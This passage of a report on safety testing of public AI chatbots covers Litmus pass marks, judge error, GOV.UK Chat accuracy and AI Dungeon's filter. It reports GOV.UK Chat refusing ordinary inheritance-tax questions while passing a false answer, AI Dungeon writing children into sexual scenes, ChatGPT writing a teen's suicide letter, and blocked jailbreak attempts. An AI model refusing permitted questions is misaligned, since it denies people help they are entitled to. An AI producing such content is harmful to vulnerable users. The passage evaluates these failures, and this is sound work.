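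GovTech still described Litmus as a proof of concept on its product page in May 2025. By November, GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) was advising agencies to test with Litmus and apply guardrails from a companion service, Sentinel, before launch. An agency that adds the guardrails after testing should test again, because the public will use the version with guardrails.

### Hard gates and comparisons

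Like Google, IMDA advises a developer to set the pass mark before testing, partly because the team then has to discuss, before it has a result to defend, which failures it could accept.

Some failures call for a hard gate, which means the developer fixes each one and retests until none remain. IMDA's examples are illegal material, such as terrorist content, and high-stakes topics, such as self-harm. A law may also set a minimum that the developer cannot lower. Passing a hard gate shows only that the developer has fixed the known cases, so the retest should include fresh prompts alongside the ones that failed. Otherwise a team could pass by blocking a few exact phrases.

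Where no absolute standard exists, IMDA suggests five comparisons. The first is with the people who previously did the work. A government chatbot that replaces a telephone line should handle requests for medical advice at least as well as the staff did. This standard suits ordinary questions but is hard to apply to attacks, because few agencies have records of how their staff respond to hundreds of attempts to provoke them. A chatbot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of people before anyone notices.

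A developer can also compare its product with similar ones on the market. However, most public league tables rank models instead of applications, so a fair match may be hard to find. And the average competitor may not be very safe.

The developer can also compare the product with its base model, the model it runs on. This is useful because building an application can make a model less safe. Goh and colleagues cite studies in which this happened after harmless extra training, a connection to a document collection or a small change in instructions. But matching the base model can be a low standard. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, last run in August 2026, tests models with hostile prompts written for Singapore. The 50 models on its leaderboard refused or safely redirected an average of 87% of the prompts, and only three models reached 95%. The prompts differ from those in Litmus, so the percentages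 are not directly comparable. Still, a team that promised only to match its base model might be promising much less than 95%.

The closest comparison for a product is its own earlier version, and testing against it can reveal an upgrade that makes things worse. On GovTech's leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus scored 92% and the newer Qwen3.7 Plus scored 84%. Part of that gap may be chance, because each model was tested on a small set of prompts, but an agency that switched models without retesting would not know whether its product had got worse. IMDA advises repeating the original tests after any major change to the model, instructions or features, and running a smaller set at regular intervals.

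If the product is too new for any of these, the developer can run a quick sample test and base the mark on the result. Goh and colleagues similarly suggest using the first results as a baseline. This risks judging the product against its own performance. A team can reduce that risk by using one batch of prompts to choose the mark and another to test whether the product passes.

IMDA allows teams to change the pass mark after testing. A team should raise it if the failures are worse than expected, and may lower it if, for example, another safeguard will catch the errors. Any change needs evidence and a written record. IMDA also warns against accepting a pass without reading the failures, because a product that is right 99% of the time may be dangerous in the remaining 1%.

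### What a 95% mark allows

According to IMDA, GovTech chose a 95% pass mark because most people who use a government chatbot mean no harm, a few will try moderately clever attacks, and no product can resist every creative attack. Agencies can adjust the figure. Litmus has 1,600 prompts covering security as well as the three groups of risk, so at 95% a chatbot can give up to 80 unsafe answers and still pass.

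The mark allows those 80 unsafe answers to fall in any category. If 100 of the prompts ask for medical advice, a chatbot could answer 80 of them unsafely and everything else safely, and still score 95% overall. The score also depends on the mix of prompts. If GovTech added 1,600 easy ones and the chatbot answered them all safely, its score would rise to 97.5% even though the product hadn't improved. A separate mark for each category prevents both problems.

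Litmus handles the worst cases with hard gates. A single piece of harmful specialised advice, or a single answer that could mislead citizens, must be investigated and fixed whatever the overall score. The second gate is difficult to enforce with Litmus alone, because none of its four categories tests factual accuracy.

Luck can also decide whether a chatbot close to the mark passes. If the prompts were a random sample, a chatbot whose true rate of safe answers was 94.5% would still pass about one time in five. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 95%, a team would have to lower the limit from 80 unsafe answers to 65.

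An agency also needs to know how many unsafe answers to expect after launch. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the chance of failure per query, which are the first two terms of the expected-harm formula. Both have to refer to the same kind of message. A 5% failure rate on hostile prompts doesn't apply to questions about parking permits. Suppose a service receives a million messages a month and one in 500 resembles the test prompts. At a 5% failure rate, those 2,000 messages would produce 100 unsafe answers a month. If one message in 50 resembled the test prompts, there would be 1,000 unsafe answers. Litmus doesn't provide this proportion, so the agency has to estimate it before launch and then measure it in real conversations.

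### What a perfect score would prove

Now suppose that a chatbot gets all 1,600 prompts right. The formula for catching rare failures also shows how high its true failure rate *p* could still be. The usual limit is the rate at which 1,600 independent, random trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures:

**(1 − p)¹⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.19%**

The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer. With 95% confidence, the chatbot fails on fewer than about one prompt in 530. The service with 2,000 risky messages a month could still give nearly four unsafe answers each month.

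This limit is too optimistic because the test prompts aren't a random sample of what people will type. GovTech's staff chose them, and the public will ask things the staff didn't think of. The prompts also aren't fully independent. The 33,600 intermediate prompts are all variations on the same 1,600 requests, so a perfect score on them wouldn't justify a limit below 0.01%, despite their number. If the original set has no prompt about, say, a new kind of fraud, its variations probably won't have one either.

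Hard gates are the strictest requirements, but they often rest on the least evidence. If only 100 prompts concern medical advice and the chatbot passes all of them, its true failure rate could still be almost 3%, the same limit as for the hospital's 100 colonoscopy reports.

The same prompt can also produce a safe answer on one try and an unsafe one on the next, because language models generate text partly at random. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured this effect by putting 5,694 safety prompts to two small open-weight models, five times each. They then ran a separate test with 150 tries per prompt.

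| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 tries per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 tries per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 tries | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the longer test | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The overall rate of unsafe answers hardly changed with more tries, so five per prompt were enough to estimate it. But five tries missed hundreds of prompts that could produce an unsafe answer. A few tries per prompt may therefore be enough for a 95% overall mark but far too few for a hard gate. If a prompt leads to an unsafe answer once in 100 tries on average, five tries will catch it 5% of the time, and 150 tries will catch it 78% of the time.

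Some of these hidden failures may be false alarms. An automated judge marked the answers, and it agreed with a human marker on only 80% of a sample of 200. Across 150 answers, even an occasional mistake by the judge could make a safe prompt look unsafe.

Few teams have the resources to try every prompt 150 times. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-try results to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. For Qwen, choosing the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed worked almost as well, and a small team could do that.

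*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends testing each prompt at least three times. In its test of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer differed from the majority verdict on 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. But a majority verdict is a poor standard for a hard gate, because a prompt that led to harmful advice in nine of 20 answers would count as safe.

### When the judge is wrong

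An automated judge can also shift the overall score across the pass mark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship, which for a safety test is:

**measured score = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)**

Here θ is the true share of safe answers, q₁ is the chance that the judge passes a safe answer, and q₀ is the chance that it catches an unsafe one. For example, suppose the true share of safe answers is 93%, and the judge passes 99.5% of safe answers but catches only 60% of unsafe ones. Of 1,600 answers, 112 are unsafe. The judge misses about 45 of them and wrongly flags about 7 safe answers, so it reports about 75 failures. The measured score is 95.3%, so the chatbot passes when it should have failed.

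A judge that is too strict causes the opposite error. If it passes 97% of safe answers and catches 90% of unsafe ones, a chatbot that gives safe answers 96% of the time scores 93.5% and fails.

Developers can correct for this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having both people and the judge mark a separate set of answers, which gives estimates of q₁ and q₀. Rearranging the formula then gives the true rate:

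**θ = (measured score + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)**

In the first example, this correction turns 95.3% back into 93%. The corrected figure needs a margin of error that covers both the main test and the human-marked set. That set must also contain enough unsafe answers. If people mark 200 random answers from a chatbot that is 95% safe, they will see only about ten unsafe ones, too few to tell whether the judge catches 60% or 80% of them.

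### Who decides what is safe enough

Like NIST and IMDA, Goh and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable, at least until the industry agrees on clearer standards. For a government chatbot, officials therefore choose how much risk the public will bear. A resident who needs a permit can't go elsewhere, as a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can. That is a good reason for agencies to publish their pass marks and results, and to keep a telephone line open.

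Goh and colleagues also argue that an application with a poor score may still be safe to release, because measures outside the model can make an attack less likely. For example, a login may discourage people from trying to make the chatbot say something offensive, since the agency would know who they were. This argument is reasonable for insults and political provocations, because the person who receives the bad answer has usually tried to get it.

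A login does much less to prevent harm from wrong specialised advice than from deliberate attacks. It won't stop a worried parent from acting on a wrong answer about a child's medicine. A team that wants to release a product despite a low score should therefore sort the product's failures by who they would harm, and show that the outside measure, such as a login, protects those people.

### From a chosen risk to a written policy

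A pass mark limits how often a product may fail, but developers and judges also need to know what counts as a failure. IBM's open-source policy tools are one way to write this down. In *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) begin by having a team decide whether to accept each risk it has identified. If the team accepts a risk, it only has to document it. Otherwise, it writes a policy to reduce the risk.

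Accepting a risk means releasing the product knowing that the harm may happen. An agency might accept that a determined user can get its chatbot to produce a mildly rude poem, because preventing this would block too many innocent requests and only the user who asked for the poem would see it. A useful record would include who accepted the risk, why, and what would reopen the decision, such as a rise in complaints. Without this record, nobody can later tell whether the agency accepted a risk or overlooked it.

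For risks that need a policy, the IBM format has a few fixed fields that people fill in with ordinary sentences. A government chatbot's policy on medical advice might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Requests for advice about a person's symptoms, medicines or treatment |
| Reply type | Polite redirection |
| Reply cannot contain | A diagnosis, a dose, or an assurance that a treatment is safe for the user |
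| Reply may contain | Clinic locations and opening hours, the number of a nurse helpline, the rules on subsidies |
| Exception | A code that records the violation if a reply breaks the policy |

GovTech's medical category is too broad on its own, but the "may contain" field narrows it by allowing the chatbot to help someone find a clinic. The reply type can be a plain refusal, a partial answer, information with a disclaimer or a transfer to a person. An agency could therefore require its chatbot to transfer a conversation about suicide to a person, and a judge could mark a plain refusal as a failure.

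The context of use changes the policy as well as the pass mark. Baracaldo and colleagues give the example of a tourist assistant that is asked about alcohol. Where adults may drink, one policy forbids the assistant from helping minors buy beer but allows it to state the legal drinking age. Where alcohol is illegal, the policy forbids all information about alcoholic drinks, including recipes and bars, and has the assistant suggest alternatives.

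Software can use the same policy file at several stages. One tool reads the policy and generates prompts designed to make a model violate it, each paired with a reply that complies. Developers can train a model on these pairs or test it with the prompts. Once the product is running, IBM's Granite Guardian model can check conversations against the policy and flag violations. Guardian makes mistakes, so an agency should measure how many violations it misses before relying on it.

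IBM tried the format on its own staff. Five people, including lawyers, security specialists and AI scientists, debated 102 draft policies and reduced them to 80, partly by removing duplicates. A sixth person, with real authority in the company, decided which to approve, as if IBM were about to deploy them. The approver rejected some policies because the risks they covered did not seem to need mitigation in that setting, in effect accepting those risks. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a policy from scratch and found the format easy to understand, although they copied the file into Word to edit it.

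Participants in both trials mostly ignored the reply type and the exception, and Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that software developers can fill these in later. That would be a mistake for a government chatbot, because whether to refuse someone in crisis or connect them to a human is a safety decision. The person with authority over the policy should make it.

The format also has no field for severity or for a tolerable failure rate. It makes everything in the "cannot contain" list a hard constraint, but no model or filter will enforce every line perfectly. An agency would have to add severity levels and failure rates itself, for example by failing the chatbot if it invents any dose and requiring 98% of replies to medical questions to follow the rest of the policy.

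## GOV.UK Chat: an official information service

GOV.UK is the British government's website, where people find out how to renew a passport, claim a benefit or pay tax. GOV.UK Chat answers questions about the site's content in ordinary language. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built a prototype in July 2023 and opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK phone app in 2026. GovTech in Singapore tests mainly for bad replies to hostile or off-limits prompts. With GOV.UK Chat, the bigger danger is that an honest person asks an ordinary question and gets a wrong or incomplete answer.

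### Why the first version fell short

The prototype used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from those passages. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GDS tested the system in five phases. The first three were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to get unwanted responses from the system. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and 1,000 invited users tried it in the fifth.

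Nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. But experts checked a sample, and GDS concluded in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the answers were not accurate enough for a site like GOV.UK. The system sometimes hallucinated, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. It also failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long to pass to the model.

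Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted GOV.UK. In the expected-harm formula, a trusted name raises the chance that someone relies on a bad output, so the same error rate does more harm on an official site than on an unknown one. One reader commented that this was reason enough to keep chatbots off GOV.UK. GDS decided to improve the system and explain its limits better.

GDS changed the model twice. A web pilot that began in November 2024 used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew users from 30 business support pages, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. A pilot in the phone app in October 2025 used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GDS then released the chatbot in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reported that the app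 had 563,000 registered users by then. Each user could choose whether to turn the chatbot on.

### Six criteria and the design behind them

GDS judged each new version by six criteria, listed in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Each change was meant to improve at least one of them without making the others worse. For each criterion, the table adds an example of a harm it could prevent and the design choice that most supports it.

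| Criterion | What it requires | Example of harm | Main design choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answers strictly follow the GOV.UK passages retrieved | Someone acts on a rule the model made up | Official sources only |
| Relevance and answer rate | Answers address the question, and out-of-scope questions get a suitable reply | Someone gives up on a benefit | Question routing |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | Someone pays the wrong tax | Links for checking |
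| Factual completeness | Answers include all necessary details | Someone misses the exception that applies to them | Partial answers that admit what is missing |
| Reliability | Performance and answers stay consistent | Two people with the same problem get different answers | Fixed formats for the model's input and output |
| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | People stop trusting official guidance | Filters before and after generation |

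These safety objectives are half-finished. GDS names a kind of failure in each one but gives no minimum standard for any of them, so an outsider can't tell whether the 90% accuracy it later reported was a pass mark or just the score at release.

In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record that explains how the system handles a question such as "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is a tax reference number). Software first checks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any. A filter blocks inappropriate questions. A language model then works out what the user wants and picks a type of reply, such as greeting the user, asking for clarification, explaining that it can't give advice or looking for an answer.

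The system searches a database of official guidance to find an answer. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but GDS leaves out types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot. GDS splits the remaining pages, about 100,000, into roughly 700,000 passages, which deals with the prototype's trouble with long pages. Each passage keeps the headings above it, because a sentence such as "You must apply within three months" could mislead without its heading if it came from a section about Scotland. The database updates whenever GOV.UK publishes or changes a page.

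Claude writes an answer from the passages the search finds. If they cover only part of the question, it can give a partial answer and point to the closest guidance. Another model call checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes this check. The answer comes with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

Restricting the sources makes the model less likely to invent a rule, but it can still apply a real rule to the wrong person. The links help only people who open them, and GDS's report on the pilots doesn't give the number who did.

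### What the pilots measured

GDS reported on both pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | Those to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each, and diaries kept by 15 people | A test of answer speeds with 144 people, and observation of 12 people |

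Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits both its data scientists and better models, but its figures don't separate their effects. It also doesn't say whether it used the same questions each time. The web pilot drew its users from business pages, while the app pilot covered every topic, so some of the change could come from the mix of questions.

Subject experts and automated tools count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. An answer that correctly covers two parts of a question but omits the third counts as inaccurate, and GDS says many of the failures are like this. The rule is sensible for official guidance, because the missing part may be an important exception. But it means the 10% of answers counted as inaccurate include both harmless omissions and dangerous falsehoods. GDS has separate criteria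 for accuracy and completeness, and publishing a score for each would show how many of the faulty answers contain something false.

User surveys don't reveal these faults. In the app pilot's survey, 73% of the 45 respondents found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, each with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Both figures are close to those for the 2023 prototype, even though accuracy improved a great deal over that period. Users can easily tell whether an answer is quick and clear, but they rarely know when it has left out a condition.

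The two pilots also recorded 508 attempts to *jailbreak* the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply. That is about one attempt for every 52 questions, which can help other agencies estimate how much hostile traffic their chatbots will receive. GDS says its safeguards stopped all 508. If the attempts were a random sample, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of such attempts succeed. But the count excludes any successful attempt that nobody noticed, and DSIT accepts that no test can guarantee that every future attempt will fail.

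### Accuracy, answer rate and speed

A chatbot can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because GOV.UK Chat couldn't confidently answer their questions as phrased. GDS then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and it now answers 88% of in-scope questions.

In the first weeks after release, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS reported in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that performance matched the recent pilot. Suppose that there were exactly 15,000 questions and all were in scope. Suppose also that the 88% and 90% rates held, and that the 90% applies only to questions that the chatbot answered. Then:

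- **Unanswered:** 15,000 × 12% = 1,800
- **Faulty answers:** 13,200 × 10% = 1,320
- **Accurate answers:** 13,200 × 90% = 11,880

Only 79% of questions would get an accurate and complete answer. The 1,320 faulty answers could have reached up to one user in six. The weakest assumption is that every question was in scope. If only half were, 900 questions would go unanswered and 660 would get faulty answers, and the chatbot would have been right to turn away the rest.

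GDS could make the chatbot more cautious. The right-hand column of this table shows invented rates for a version that declines more of the questions that are difficult for it.

| Of 15,000 in-scope questions | 88% answered, 90% accurate | 78% answered, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered | 1,800 | 3,300 |
| Faulty answers | 1,320 | 585 |
| Accurate answers | 11,880 | 11,115 |

The cautious version avoids 735 faulty answers but loses 765 accurate ones, so it is better if a faulty answer does at least slightly more harm than an accurate one does good. That is probably true for a question about a tax bill, because someone who gets no answer can search the website or phone a helpline, while someone who gets a wrong answer may not know they need to. For a question about the size of a passport photo, the less cautious version may be better.

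The choice will matter more as use grows. Some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day. *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), a government press release, cites research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. If 50,000 calls a day were each replaced by one in-scope question to the chatbot, then at the pilot rates it would leave 6,000 questions unanswered and give 4,400 faulty answers a day.

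GDS also has to trade speed against accuracy. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, partly because the more accurate models were slower. Users found this acceptable but were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS could show the beginning of an answer while the model is still writing the rest. Users liked this, but GDS would have to redesign some of its safeguards, because the final filter currently checks the answer before the user sees any of it. GDS puts accuracy first, which is reasonable because users might otherwise wait a long time on the phone.

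### Tests on tax questions

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the chatbot some common tax questions in May 2026. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

One good answer was to a question about whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return. The chatbot correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and added that other factors could still require a return.

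Another answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, which is a tax on the increase in an asset's value. The chatbot said that no tax would arise, but the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Someone who paid £150,000 for a second home and gives it away when it is worth £250,000 could owe tax on a gain of £100,000, despite receiving no money.

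The remaining answer could have been right, but the question didn't include enough information to tell. LITRG's question mentioned a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the "heating payment" had to be given back. The chatbot replied "No", but the answer depends on whether total taxable income is over £35,000. Someone with that pension who also earned £3,000 from a part-time job would be over the threshold. Later in its answer, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but LITRG worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

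LITRG found GOV.UK Chat less accurate on tax than GDS's 90% figure for all topics, but it gave no percentage and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Its tests show that serious errors happen but not how often they do. They also show that links and caveats can come too late in an answer to correct a confident opening. A better answer to the pension question would begin with "It depends on your total income".

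The chatbot also refused several times when a writer for the consumer organisation Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. In one message, it explained that the draft answer might be unclear or misleading, or might count as professional advice. The filters blocked a question that many families ask but let through the false answer about the house. A filter that looks for advice can miss a false statement of fact. Which? also asked about tax on rental income and got a mostly correct answer that omitted several details, including that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

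### The government's reply

Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, had already criticised the chatbot in *The Times*. Horton (2026), in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*, reports that his examples concerned capital gains tax and tax-free childcare. DSIT rejected the criticism and told National Technology News, for *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, that the chatbot had answered Neidle's questions appropriately. (This reply came before LITRG published its tests and doesn't address them.)

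Both sides could have a point in the childcare example. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) recounts that the user asked what would happen if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. This may be correct, since parents lose the benefit only if their expected adjusted net income is over £100,000. But the answer left out the limit, and the user would be exactly at it, so a few pounds of bank interest could push them over. Under GDS's own strict scoring, this omission should probably make the answer count as inaccurate.

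Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told *The Times* before the launch that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's report on the pilots compares the chatbot with consumer AI assistants but gives no error rate for human advisers. In its transparency record, DSIT states that the chatbot has "no comparable legacy process", although the government hopes it will take over some of the helplines' work. Murray could still be right, since helpline staff also make mistakes and might do badly if experts marked their answers as strictly as the chatbot's.

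A fair comparison would put the same questions to helpline staff and the chatbot, and have experts mark the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. It would also need to allow follow-up questions, because an adviser who hears "my pension is £33,000" can ask about other income. Some advisers can also look at the caller's records or pass a hard case to a specialist. GDS is working on a way to hand users over to departmental staff, but GOV.UK Chat didn't have one at launch.

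Users bear most of the consequences of a wrong answer. According to Which?, users who follow one still owe the correct tax and may face a penalty. HMRC, the tax authority, may be bound by its own wrong advice if relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power. Which? thinks this rule is unlikely to help GOV.UK Chat users because the app repeatedly tells them to check the guidance. The app's links and warnings may well protect the government from liability, although Air Canada's link to the correct page did not protect the airline.

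The public also gets mixed messages about how far to trust the chatbot. The launch press release promises "clear, reliable answers", while the app labels the tool experimental and tells people to check its answers. In *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026), GDS describes the risk of inaccuracy as "small", but one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is not a small risk for someone asking about a tax bill.

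### How general chatbots compare

People who don't use GOV.UK Chat may ask ChatGPT or a similar product instead, so its accuracy relative to those products also matters. GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used AI assistants, but its report on the pilots doesn't include the other assistants' scores.

Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and their partners built CitizenQuery-UK, a public test of general models with 22,066 questions and reference answers (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). They collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write questions that people of different ages, incomes and regions might ask, in the style of posts on forums such as Reddit. The same model wrote each reference answer from the relevant page. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-answer pairs.

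The researchers tested 11 models, seven of them on about 7,400 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500. Software split each answer into separate claims, and a small language model judged whether the reference answer supported each one. The score combines two measures:

**precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer**

**recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer (at most 1)**

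**F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

For example, if the reference answer contains five facts and a model makes eight claims, four of them supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8 and the score is 0.62. The table shows results for five of the models when they were given no sample answers to imitate.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Questions declined | Extra claims per answer |
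|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

None of the 11 general models declined more than 1.4% of the questions, whereas GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. ChatGPT 5.2 has the highest median in the table but only the fourth-highest mean, because most of its answers were nearly perfect and a minority were very poor. Users can't easily tell which kind of answer they have received.

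When the researchers gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six also scored lower. None of the five scores fell by more than 0.05, so this is weak evidence that brevity reduces accuracy.

In one of the Open Data Institute's examples of these errors, the output from Llama 3.1 8B was that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could lead a parent to go to court unnecessarily. In another, GPT-OSS-20B gave a false condition for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Someone who believes they don't qualify won't apply and may never find out they were entitled to the money, so an agency that waits for complaints will miss this kind of harm.

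The scoring method has a weakness that matters for such cases. Recall counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. Suppose a reference answer has five facts, including an income limit. A model that omits the limit but splits one of the other four facts into two claims still gets full marks for recall. Claude 4.5 Haiku's score of 0.87 also looks too high. It made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers, which average only about 500 characters, so it must often have received credit for repetition or for claims that the reference didn't support.

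These scores can't be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%. The researchers did not test GOV.UK Chat, they gave partial credit where GDS gives none, and they did not let the models search the web. Newer models have replaced most of those they tested.

The fact-checking charity Full Fact later asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented old figures as current or gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. GOV.UK Chat's frequently updated database should reduce the problem of old figures, but it doesn't show which nation the user lives in, so the chatbot still has to ask.

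### One score for every topic

GDS publishes one accuracy figure for all topics. Like the overall mark in Litmus, it can hide a weak category. Suppose 60% of questions are simple and the chatbot gets 98% of them right, while the other 40% are about tax and benefits and it gets 78% of those right. The average is 90%, but more than one in five answers about tax and benefits are faulty. These invented figures fit both GDS's average and LITRG's impression that tax answers are worse. Tax and benefits are among the topics people ask about most.

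Scoring each topic separately would help, but the consequences of an error can vary within a topic. A wrong answer about photo size delays a passport application, while a wrong answer about whether a child is British could cause years of trouble. GDS could instead group questions by what happens if the answer is wrong and set an objective for each group. The levels here are illustrative.

| Question | Harm to prevent | Possible objective |
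|---|---|---|
| "What size is a passport photo?" | A delayed application | At least 95% of answers are accurate |
| "Do I owe tax on this?" | An unexpected bill or penalty | No more than one answer in 200 says "no" without the conditions that could make it "yes" |
| "Can I claim this benefit?" | An eligible person never applies | No more than one answer in 200 wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify |

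GDS would need to test about 600 representative questions of that kind, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 200. That is feasible for GDS, which has already reviewed more than 1,300 in-scope questions from one pilot.

GDS argues that its improvements have to work across hundreds of thousands of pages, so it can't write special fixes for individual questions. That is a fair reason not to correct the answer about the gifted house by hand. But GDS could apply a general rule that, for every question about a payment or a tax bill, the chatbot must state any threshold and ask for missing facts before it answers "no". The system already sorts messages by what the user wants, so it could apply the rule to these questions and handle others, such as those about passport photos, as it does now.

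## AI Dungeon: a tool for interactive fiction

AI Dungeon has to make up almost everything it writes, which would be a failure in GOV.UK Chat. It is a text game in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, released it in December 2019, and it had more than a million players within two months. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told the magazine Utah Business that a player might hand a dragon a pastry and end up opening a bakery with it.

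Factual errors do little harm in AI Dungeon, as in Google's example of a story app. Players also want much of the content that other products filter out. They can't write war stories without deaths or crime stories without criminals, and many write sexual stories about adults. Some have more personal reasons for wanting this content. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a survivor of child sexual assault called the game a therapeutic tool because a player can pause or edit a scene at any time.

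An objective of "no disturbing content" would therefore make the product useless to many of its users. Latitude has to identify the harms that stay serious even when the text is fiction.

### Harms that fiction does not excuse

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, bans sexual content involving minors, including in fiction, but allows models to address child abuse as a subject. If a user asks for a story about a pupil having sex with a teacher, the model should refuse but can offer one about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail. It can also discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way, which matters to survivors.

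Dangerous instructions are still dangerous when a character recites them. A novel can show a chemist making methamphetamine, but if the scene gives exact quantities, temperatures and times, a reader can follow it as a recipe. OpenAI wants its models to leave out such details whatever the context. Leaving them out does little harm to the novel, since few readers would miss them. A developer can check a scene by deleting the names and dialogue and asking whether the rest would still help someone do the dangerous thing.

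Some creative writing can hurt the person who asks for it. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes 2025 research in which ChatGPT wrote a suicide letter for a supposed teenager to give their parents. The same letter could belong in a novel, so the risk depends on who is asking and why. Young players may also run into violent or sexual content that an adult would have chosen to see.

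### The filter of April 2021

Players noticed in the game's first months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). The game also introduced sex that nobody had asked for, for example when a player tried to mount a dragon. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this improved the game's erotica, because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead.

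In July 2020, Latitude began using GPT-3, a more powerful model from OpenAI. OpenAI required most customers to filter profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were typing words that led the game to write about sexual encounters with children. Wired reported that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately.

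In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude gives a different account of how this began. The company says it became aware of such stories among those that players had published, and that it opened the discussions with OpenAI. It also says OpenAI gave it very little time to choose between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked even fantasy violence. In both accounts, the material existed and OpenAI insisted on a change.

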